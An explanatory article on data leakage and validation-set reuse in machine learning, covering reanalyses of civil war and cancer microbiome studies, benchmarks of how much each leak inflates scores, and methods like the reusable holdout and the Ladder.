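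A systematic search found 124 papers, of which twelve focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four appeared in top-ten journals of political science and international relations.

Three of the errors involved missing values, which are common in data on poor and unstable countries. Researchers often fill the gaps with estimates based on the rest of the table, a step called imputation. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) did this for the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused an incorrectly imputed data set.

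Imputation can leak the answer into the data. Suppose a country's economic growth is missing for a year in which war broke out. If the imputation program uses the outcome column, it will fill in a low number because growth was low in other war years. The prediction model then uses that low number to predict war. The prediction seems to be based on economics, but the growth figure came from the answer. Even if the program doesn't use the outcome column, imputing the training and test data together lets values from the test cases affect the training data.

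The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019), used illegitimate features. (This is not the Kaufman who defined leakage.) Some of its inputs were proxies for civil war itself, so its models were almost perfectly accurate.

After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, Wang's, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. If anything, the comparison was unfair to logistic regression, because researchers had designed the logistic regression models to explain past wars rather than to predict new ones.

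The leaks also affected logistic regression, but the complex models gained more from them, as in Ifat and colleagues' sleep study. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to the complex models' greater capacity to fit accidental patterns. In political science, the leaks made a new way of doing research seem justified.

The reanalysis removes the evidence from four papers that machine learning helps to predict civil war, but it does not prove that machine learning can never help. The field also has too few wars to detect small differences between models. Another paper, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant advantage over the simpler models in the paper. Nine of the twelve papers gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty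 when comparing models.

### How many papers are affected

Kapoor and Narayanan have published their count of affected papers three times, first in a 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, then in the journal article, and also on their Princeton University project website, which has the same title as the preprint.

| Version | Papers reporting errors | Fields | Affected papers |
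|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 2022 | 20 | 17 | 329 |
| Journal article, August 2023 | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| Website, May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

The total fell between 2022 and 2023 although the number of sources rose, probably because the count became stricter. The preprint listed all 62 papers from a review of radiology and all 30 from a review of computer security, whereas the 2024 list has 16 and 22. Those two changes alone remove 54 papers.

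Kapoor and Narayanan call their figures a lower bound for two reasons. Each field has its own words for these errors, so they could not search systematically for reviews that report them and must have missed some. Most reviewers also read only the published papers, not the code, and according to the preprint, nobody could have found any of the four errors in the civil war studies by reading the papers alone.

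The figures do not measure what share of all papers have leaks. Where the 2024 list gives the number of papers reviewed, the affected share ranges from 15% in a review of neuroimaging (18 of 122) to 100% in one of satellite imaging (17 of 17). Reviewers also tend to look where they suspect trouble. One review of studies that predict court decisions and other legal outcomes accounts for 156 of the 648 papers, so the total would be almost a quarter lower without it.

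The count also combines very different kinds of error. Seven of the sources, which account for 79 papers, list only the lack of a separate test set. That is a serious fault, but a reader can often spot it from the paper, and many statisticians would call it overfitting rather than leakage. An error also doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is false, though according to the website it does leave the evidence below the accepted standard. No researcher is immune, according to the website, and Narayanan admits to several such failures in his own applied work.

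### A retracted cancer study

In March 2020, *Nature* published a study by Poore, Knight and colleagues reporting that tumours contain characteristic mixtures of microbes. The researchers searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, for microbial DNA. Their models could tell one cancer type from all others, mostly with 95% to 100% accuracy. Some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the study had 610 citations and was key to founding the company Micronoma.

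Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because the models relied on microbes that would not be expected in humans. The most important microbe in the model for an adrenal cancer was Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of it, and that sample was not from an adrenal tumour.

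The virus became informative when Poore's team normalised the data, adjusting the microbe counts to remove differences caused by laboratories' equipment and methods. Normalisation gave 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours the same value, 3.078874655, although their original counts were all zero. Only 77 other samples in the collection had a value that low. A model could therefore recognise adrenal tumours by that number.

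To test how large this effect was, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and microbes for which every original count was zero, so a model could learn nothing from the counts. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values from the *Nature* study and ran that study's code on 12,803 tumours. The median model found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the models did at least as well as the published ones. This accuracy can only have come from the normalisation.

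Testing on held-out data could not have revealed the error, because the normalised values marked the cancer type in both the training and test samples. In Kapoor and Narayanan's terms, this looks like pre-processing the training and test data together, with access to the answer. Gihawi and colleagues, though, call leakage during "supervised normalization" only a possibility. They showed that the normalised data contained the cancer type but could not tell which step had put it there.

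They also found that the original analysis had mistaken large amounts of human DNA for bacterial DNA, an error unrelated to leakage. The original study counted an average of 560,000 Streptococcus DNA fragments per bladder cancer sample, while the reanalysis found 36. Gihawi and colleagues consider either error enough to invalidate the study.

The original team at first defended its results. *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, its reply from early 2024, maintained that each cancer type has its own microbial signature and pointed to confirmation in an independent group of patients. *Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, some findings are affected and the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". The notice does not mention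 leakage, so the evidence for leakage is the reanalysis rather than the retraction. Knight later called the retraction warranted but said that the main conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

By then other researchers had built on the data. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a recount of 5,734 samples, lists at least a dozen studies that reused the original counts. One used the normalised values to predict how long patients would survive. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin report in *Retraction Note* that they repeated their analysis with updated methods after the *Nature* retraction, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper.

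## How much does each kind of leakage inflate a score?

Leakage can produce a near-perfect score even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a computer generates 10,000 random numbers for each of 150 imaginary patients, then labels 75 of the patients at random as having cancer. No model can predict these labels better than a coin toss. A researcher who doesn't know the data is random runs a t-test on each of the 10,000 columns of numbers to see how clearly the two groups differ, and keeps the 300 columns with the clearest differences.

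In a typical kept column, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is too little to tell the patients apart. But the researcher can add up all 300 columns, reversing the sign wherever the healthy group has the higher average. The groups' average totals are then about seven standard deviations apart, and a cut-off halfway between them classifies almost every patient correctly. *A Case Study*, part of an online textbook, reports a simulation of this size in which the 300 chosen columns separated the random classes perfectly.

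Cross-validating after the columns have been chosen doesn't expose the mistake. In each of ten rounds, the model trains on 135 patients and learns which group tends to have the higher value in each column. The same differences tend to show up in the other 15 patients, because the researcher chose the columns for differences across all 150, so the score is close to 100%. To get an unbiased score, the researcher has to choose the columns again in each round, using only the 135 training patients. The differences then don't tend to recur in the other 15, and accuracy falls to about 50%.

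The simulation imitates a real project with 75 samples in each class and about 10,000 measurements per sample. The researcher needed an accuracy of 80%, but a broad search with properly nested feature selection reached just under 60%. Selecting the features first must have seemed like a way to reach the target.

Cancer researchers made the same mistake with gene-expression data, which record how active thousands of genes are in a few dozen tissue samples. Some reported a cross-validated error of zero for prediction rules that used only a few genes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reanalysed two published data sets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. When they repeated the gene selection in every round of cross-validation, the error was no longer zero.

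*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns against selecting columns before cross-validating. Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation*, which draw on the textbook, call this "the wrong way to do cross validation". The textbook makes an exception for steps that don't use the labels, such as keeping the columns that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) disputes this exception because such steps can also bias the score. It was hard to say how much any of this matters in ordinary data until somebody measured many kinds of leakage in the same way.

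### One deliberate error at a time

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this inflation on 2,047 datasets, most of them from the public collection OpenML. All are tables with a yes-or-no label to predict, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 columns. For each kind of leakage, Roth ran the same analysis twice, once correctly and once with a single deliberate error, using the same five folds and random seed. The inflation is the difference between the two AUCs.

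| Error in the leaky version | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the columns using all rows | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and compressing the columns using all rows | −0.007 |
| Selecting columns using all rows, few columns (72 datasets) | +0.001 |
| Selecting columns using all rows, many columns (49 datasets) | +0.018 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, using all rows | +0.021 |
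| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Keeping the best of ten models by test score | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |
| Splitting at random although the data have a time order (14 datasets) | +0.023 |

Differences below about 0.003 could come from randomness in training.

### Steps that ignore the labels

Scaling a column means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a model can compare, say, age with income. Suppose the average age is 50.2 among all 1,900 patients and 50.3 among the 1,520 in the training set. Either way, the developer subtracts the same number from every patient's age, so the model learns practically the same thing. Even with only 50 rows, scaling on all the data raised the AUC by just 0.005. Roth argues that textbooks and courses, which constantly warn about this error, have their priorities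 backwards.

The result doesn't show that the faulty imputation in the civil war studies or the faulty normalisation in the cancer microbiome study was harmless, because those steps may have used the labels. Target encoding does use them. It replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of positive cases in it. If a postcode has two patients and one of them is in the test set, that patient's own diagnosis makes up half of the number the model receives. Including test cases in the encoding added 0.021 to the score in datasets with categories, whereas numbering the categories, which doesn't use the labels, added less than 0.001.

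Selecting columns also uses the labels, but it inflated scores little in datasets with far more rows than columns. With only 18 columns, there are few chances for one to look predictive by luck. Inflation rose to an average of 0.018 in datasets with more than one column per ten rows, and to as much as 0.10 in individual datasets with about as many columns as rows. The noise example has a much higher ratio, with 67 columns per row.

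### Choosing by test score

Keeping the best of ten models by test score raised the AUC in 92% of the datasets. Suppose ten models each have a true AUC of 0.80, and their test scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten scores will average about 0.83, with the extra 0.03 due to chance.

But Roth's ten models were not equally good, since they came from a pool of 19 random forests, logistic regressions and single decision trees. The correct version picked one model at random, so part of the 0.040 is a real improvement from choosing a better model. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size.

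That estimate relies on the experiment with random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices in training. No seed is better than another in the long run, so Roth counts the whole gain from reporting the best seed as luck. But the size of that gain is uncertain. It was 0.045 in that experiment, but in a second one, choosing the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which involves no randomness. Roth doesn't reconcile the two experiments. A random forest's AUC typically varied by only about 0.003 between seeds, so the seed alone can hardly explain a gain of 0.045. If 0.016 is more accurate, luck probably accounts for well below 90% of the gain from choosing models.

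The comparison itself also has a problem. When Roth repeated the experiment with a single model on each side, leaving nothing to choose, the average difference should have been zero, but it was −0.021. Roth attributes this to the noise of a single test score, but noise should largely cancel out over 2,047 datasets. More likely the two versions differed in some systematic way, in which case the figure of 0.040 could be wrong by about 0.02. In a related experiment on choosing among algorithms, the gain was 0.013 whether Roth compared eleven algorithms or used only one, although with one it should have been zero. Arithmetic alone shows that choosing by test score inflates the score, but these figures are too rough to rank this leak precisely against others.

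### Copies of test rows

When test rows also appear in the training data, the inflation depends on how well the model can memorise. A nearest-neighbour model finds the copy of a test row and repeats its label. An unrestricted decision tree can split the data until the copy has its own branch. Logistic regression can't do this because it has only one weight per column, and each weight applies to every row.

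Roth copied 5%, 10% or 30% of the test rows into the training data and tried six kinds of model. With 10% copied, scores were inflated least for naive Bayes, a very simple probability model, followed by logistic regression, boosted trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and single decision trees. The difference in inflation between logistic regression and decision trees grew from 0.011 with 5% copied to 0.064 with 30%.

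Developers create such copies by accident when they duplicate rare cases before splitting the data. A popular alternative called SMOTE creates artificial patients whose values lie between those of real ones. In Roth's data, SMOTE inflated scores by about as much as duplication did.

### How much a larger sample helps

To see how inflation changes with sample size, Roth took random subsamples of the larger datasets.

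| Rows | Scaling | Best model | Best seed | Duplicating rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.005 | +0.115 | +0.137 | +0.247 |
| 500 | 0.000 | +0.049 | +0.060 | +0.109 |
| 2,000 | +0.001 | +0.053 | +0.059 | +0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.000 | +0.039 | +0.005 | not tested |

With 50 rows, trying ten seeds could raise an uninflated AUC of 0.60 to 0.74. Copies also matter most in small samples, because the model has few other examples to learn from. With 10,000 rows, choosing models still added 0.039, but Roth attributes about 90% of that to real differences between models. Random forests were better than logistic regression on many of these datasets, and model selection is meant to find such differences.

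The gain from picking the best seed drops from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. Luck in a test score should shrink with the square root of the number of rows, which would leave a gain of about 0.037 at 5,000. Part of the drop may reflect a change of datasets, since the figures up to 2,000 rows come from 239 datasets and the later ones from only 152. The drop therefore doesn't establish that picking the best seed is harmless with 5,000 rows.

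### Training on the future

A random split of data collected over several years lets a model train on later cases and predict earlier ones. If fraudsters change their methods every few months, the training data will include examples of methods that came into use after some of the test cases. In a temporal split, the model trains on past cases and predicts future ones, as it would in use. The model also starts with less training data, which by itself lowers the score, so Roth compared the temporal splits with random splits of the same sizes.

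The random split inflated scores by an average of 0.023 in the 14 datasets with genuine dates. It made no meaningful difference in 92 datasets of currency prices, where past patterns are of little use for predicting the future. The 0.023 average isn't very reliable. Only 8 of the 14 datasets showed any inflation, and in one of them, on credit card fraud, the inflation was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 in the full 284,000. If Roth's average uses the larger figure, replacing it with the smaller one would lower the average to about 0.015.

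### Error bars that are too short

Roth also checked the error bars on cross-validated scores. Suppose five folds have AUCs of 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88. Their average is 0.85 and their standard deviation is 0.022. The usual method divides 0.022 by the square root of five and multiplies by 1.96 to get a margin of 0.02, which gives a 95% interval from 0.83 to 0.87.

Roth tested such intervals by holding out half of each dataset, cross-validating on the other half, and checking whether the interval contained the model's AUC on the held-out half. The interval contained that AUC only 55% of the time. The usual method ignores the overlap between the folds' training sets and uses a multiplier meant for large samples. Correcting the multiplier raised the rate to 70%. Leaving out the division by the square root of five, which widens the example's interval to 0.81 to 0.89, raised it to 87%.

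However, the figure of 55% exaggerates the problem, because the AUC on the set-aside half is also an estimate. If both halves have equal sampling errors, even a perfect 95% interval would contain the other half's result only about 83% of the time. The wider interval may therefore be wide enough, but the usual one still falls far short of 83%. This agrees with the simulation by Bates and colleagues, who could compare their intervals with the true error.

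### A smaller benchmark with similar results

Roth's comparison is the largest of its kind, but Roth worked alone, used language models as the main tools for analysis and writing, and has not yet released the raw results. Roth split the datasets into two halves and found that the results from each agreed closely. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it would not reveal an error in the code used for both halves. Roth also planted the leaks deliberately, and real leaks may behave differently.

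*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) offers a partial check by comparing five kinds of leakage on six public datasets and two artificial ones, each with between 150 and 6,366 rows. The benchmark uses three kinds of model and reports inflation in points of AUC, where one point is 0.01.

| Leak | Average inflation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
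| Feature selection | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of 20% of the test rows | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with the column's median | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

In both benchmarks, steps that ignore the labels make almost no difference to scores on such data, but leakage through labels or duplicate records inflates them. Sharma didn't test choosing models or seeds by their test scores, so Roth's largest and most doubtful figures remain unchecked.

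The averages also depend heavily on how Sharma set up the leaks. For target encoding, Sharma added a meaningless categorical column to each dataset, with about five rows per value. The leak inflated logistic regression's score by 5.87 points when each value had two rows, and by 0.61 points when each had 50. For feature selection, Sharma added at least 150 columns of noise. Several of the datasets are also so easy that a model without leakage scores above 0.98, which leaves little room for inflation. On a harder dataset, a survey about extramarital affairs, target encoding added 9.79 points.

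Flexible models don't always gain the most from a leak. Copies added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression, consistent with Roth's ranking. But leaked feature selection added about 2.5 points for logistic regression and nearest neighbours and only 0.74 for random forests, perhaps because a forest can ignore many useless columns by itself.

### Data with families, patients and hospitals

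Both benchmarks mostly treat rows as unrelated. Roth tested a grouped split on only one dataset, about clicks on advertisements, where keeping each advertisement's rows on the same side of the split lowered the AUC by 0.01. Public collections usually remove the ID columns needed for such a test. The sleep classifiers' scores fell steeply, so 0.01 would be a misleading general guide.

Examples can be related without sharing an ID. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some kill bacteria. Researchers who find a useful one often test many slight variations of it, and evolution also produces families of similar peptides. In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how strongly 11,059 peptides act against the bacterium *E. coli*. They compared a random split with one that keeps similar peptides on the same side, using training sets of equal size. They scored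 the models by the correlation between predicted and measured strength, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Random split | Similar peptides kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.599 | 0.516 |
| Neural network | 0.664 | 0.505 |

The neural network's clear advantage disappeared, as it did for the sleep classifiers. Lavertu and colleagues also found that, within one random split, the network's correlation was 0.729 for test peptides that shared at least 80% of their sequence with a training peptide, but 0.498 for those that shared at most 50%. There were 1,494 of the first kind and only 231 of the second, so the overall score mostly measured how well the network handled variations on familiar peptides. That score may be useful to a chemist improving a known drug, but it overstates how well the network would do on a new family.

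In pathology, almost all of the patients in a test can also appear in the training data. Several recent AI models that answer questions about microscope images of tumours are trained and tested largely on data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the collection behind the retracted microbiome study. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced the patient codes and found that one widely used training set contained 92.3% of the patients in one test and all of those in another. A third test shared 83.1% of its patients with the training set its creators had published alongside it.

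It is less clear how much this overlap raises scores. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, WSI-LLaVA, on both familiar and new patients. In four comparisons, it scored 3.4 to 7.5 points higher on the familiar patients, depending on the kind of question or cancer. The largest gap, for questions about microscopic detail, rests on only 14 questions about new patients. The model answered nine of them correctly, and one more correct answer would have nearly closed the gap. One group of patients is also part of another, so the agreement among the four comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

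Comparing published scores also can't confirm or rule out a large effect, because the models differ in many other ways. On the test with 92.3% overlap, WSI-LLaVA scored 82.5%, but a model called SlideChat scored 81.2% with no detected overlap, and another model scored 46.5% with 94.3% overlap. The effect can be much larger in other designs. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bussola and colleagues that found up to 41 points of inflation when small pieces of one patient's images were on both sides of the split.

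### Why the kidney disease comparison is only a correlation

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and scored each for leakage. The main leak was from measurements that define the disease, such as creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A model that receives these measurements can reconstruct the diagnosis instead of predicting it. The average reported accuracy was 95.5% in the 14 studies with high leakage scores and 80.2% in the five with low scores.

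The two groups of studies used different data, so the difference of 15 points may not all be the effect of leakage, though Hossain and colleagues largely read it that way. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies, but none of the low-leakage ones, used the same dataset of 400 patients from India. If sick patients are easy to tell from healthy ones in that dataset, those eight studies would have high accuracies with or without a leak. The low-leakage group also had some leakage, as one of its five studies used albumin in the urine, another of the measurements that define the disease.

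Hossain and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the data affect accuracy more than the leak does. They first trained four models without the defining measurements, and these scored between 92.5% and 97.5%, far above the 80.2% average of the low-leakage studies. Adding the measurements raised accuracy by between 1.25 and 7.5 points, to almost 100%.

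## Does using the same validation set again and again make it unreliable?

Reusing a validation set can make it unreliable even when the data contain no leak. Each time developers use a score to decide which model to keep or what to try next, a little information about the held-out examples reaches the model. In theory, the set can become unreliable quickly, but heavily used benchmarks have remained much more reliable than the theory suggests, and researchers have only partly explained why.

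### The best of 100 equal models

Suppose a developer trains 100 spam filters, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 e-mails. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best-scoring filter seems to be about 83.2% accurate but will still get only 80% of new e-mails right.

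Real filters tend to fail on the same odd e-mails, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two filters with independent errors would differ on 32% of the e-mails, with one right and the other wrong. If they differ on only 8%, ρ is 0.75 and the gain falls from 3.2 points to 1.6. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that image classifiers make very similar predictions, so a test set can be reused more times before it becomes unreliable.

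Hoeffding's inequality can also allow for the number of models, if the developer lists them all before seeing any scores. For 1,000 e-mails, the margin is 4.3 points for one model. The margin that covers every model at once is 6.4 points for 100 models and only 8.0 for 10,000.

### When earlier scores shape the next model

Developers rarely draw up such a list. They look at a score, change something and test again, which is called adaptive reuse. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this. In a contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, a contestant could submit 1,000 lists of random guesses. The best list will score about 52.6% by luck. The contestant can do better by taking the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and using their majority answer for each example. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than wrong on these particular labels,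 and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined list should score about 61%, but it is still guesswork and would get about 50% on any other examples.

Reusing a validation set can make it unreliable even when an analyst uses it only to double-check each variable, which sounds like good practice. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, all of them random noise. The analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. About 500 variables pass this test by chance. A classifier based on a vote of 500 of them was over 63% accurate on the held-out examples but 50% accurate on fresh ones. If the classifier had been chosen without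 looking at the held-out data, the margin of error would have been 1.4 points.

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that competitions have the same problem, because contestants see a score after each submission and can use it to adjust the next one.

### Two ways to release less information

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, the reusable holdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but query the held-out data only through a program. For each question, such as how accurate a model is, the program computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers are within, say, four points of each other, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

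The program also adds noise to the four-point threshold. The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single record can affect a published result. If no single example has much effect on the answers, the analyst can't learn much about the quirks of the sample. In the noise simulation, the reusable holdout prevented overfitting and reported the accuracy to within about four points. When 20 of the variables carried real information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

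However, the simulation used looser settings than the proof requires. Suppose an analyst wants to ask 100 questions, ten of which may reveal overfitting, and get every answer within ten points of the truth with 95% confidence. The published formula requires about 14 million held-out examples for this. The proof shows that safe reuse is possible, but few projects could gather enough data to rely on its guarantee.

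Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards, where contestants mainly need to know the best score so far. For each submission, the organiser does the following:

1. Score the submission on the hidden labels.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, such as one point, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

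If the published best is 80%, a submission that scores 80.7% leaves it unchanged, but one that scores 81.3% raises it to 81%. The attack with random guesses mostly fails because the contestant can no longer tell which lists scored slightly above 50%.

The proof counts the different score histories a contestant could see on the leaderboard. With a step of one point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, which limits the number of histories. Each history leads a given contestant to one next submission, so the number of models the contestant could ever submit is also limited. Somebody could in principle list all these models before the contest, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the whole list. Under the Ladder, the error therefore grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas an attacker can make it grow with the square root if the organiser publishes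 every score in full.

A good step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the step automatically. It publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a photo quality contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, and got almost the same rankings as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable. The evidence that it helps comes from a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, in which Kaggle's ordinary scoring became badly biased and the Ladder's bias stayed small.

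### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no such protection, yet their results seem to have stayed reliable. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions and compared the public rankings, which contestants could consult throughout, with the final rankings, which were based on data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

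In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then retested old and new models on the new sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set |
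|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | A VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Accuracy on new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively, far too many for chance to explain such drops. But the models' ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

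The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. Each extra point on the original test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. This suggests that years of reuse had not inflated the original scores. If it had, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

The other explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the new photographs were slightly harder. To build the new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues asked online workers which photographs showed a given object, and recorded how often workers selected each one. They made three versions of the set, all with correct labels. In the version closest to the original, workers selected the average photograph 73% of the time, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. Models scored 3.2 points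 lower when the average was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%. Choosing clearer photographs thus raised accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the difference between the least and most accurate convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

Recht and colleagues concluded that a difference in the data was the leading explanation and reuse an unlikely one. They did not rule out reuse completely, because it could have raised all the models' scores by about the same amount without changing their ranking. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the workers' selection rates again and corrected a statistical bias in how the new photographs had been matched to the old ones. This left only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. Reuse may account for some of that remainder, but so may other differences between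 the photographs.

Someone using the original test sets would therefore usually have picked the better of two models, but would have misjudged its accuracy on new photographs by about ten percentage points, mostly for reasons unrelated to reuse.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Many researchers choose their models' settings on the same data they use for the published score. With some benchmarks they have little choice, because the organisers keep the official test labels secret. To measure how much this matters, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 random combinations of settings at a time. They then compared the test scores of the combination that did best on the test set and the one that did best on a separate validation set.

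Choosing settings on the test set raised scores by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight types of model on the test set, the average ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two. But when they tuned only one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. A reader can't compare two published scores fairly without knowing how each team chose its settings.

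For 35 of the 40 models, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because the inflation always raises the score, while ordinary variation averages out. The experiment also didn't test adaptive reuse, which is more dangerous. The 30 combinations were random, so no score influenced what was tried next, and the results measure only the effect of picking the best of 30. On Roth's tabular datasets, choosing by test score appeared to inflate scores more, though those figures were rough.

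### Strategies that fit into a few words

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason adaptive reuse does so little damage. If developers respond only to clear improvements over the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the related idea that successful strategies can be described very briefly. (This is Aaron Roth, who also worked on the reusable holdout, not the Roth who compared kinds of leakage.) If the result of hundreds of experiments can be summarized as a type of network and a few settings, little information about the validation examples can have reached the final model.

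This is hard to test on people, who can't forget what they have seen, but an AI agent can start without that memory. Bertran and colleagues used several copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, trained one model after another and saw each model's validation score. A second summarised the strategy behind each new best model in a short prompt. A third, the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data. The eight datasets covered census incomes, artificial gene data, the sentiment of sentences, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling and people's preferences between chatbot answers.

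With prompts of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 best-so-far models. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In one language modelling run, 16 tokens were enough, but the results were much worse with eight. Reproducers with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts carried useful information.

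A short prompt does not by itself give a useful guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the formal margin for 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points. The second experiment gives a much tighter margin because the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best, not its score. This explorer did as well as the one with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

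With these one-bit answers, it is easy to count the possible histories. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and at most seven improvements, and fixed both limits in advance. For N possible histories, the margin is

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the 5% chance of error divided equally among the seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so N is 1, and with 5,000 examples the margin is 2.4 points. By the seventh improvement, the other six could have come at any of the remaining 49 queries. That makes about 14 million histories, but because the formula takes their logarithm, the margin only rises to 4.7 points. For a single model tested once, it would be 1.9. The measured differences between validation and fresh data, on the five datasets where the guarantee applies, were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

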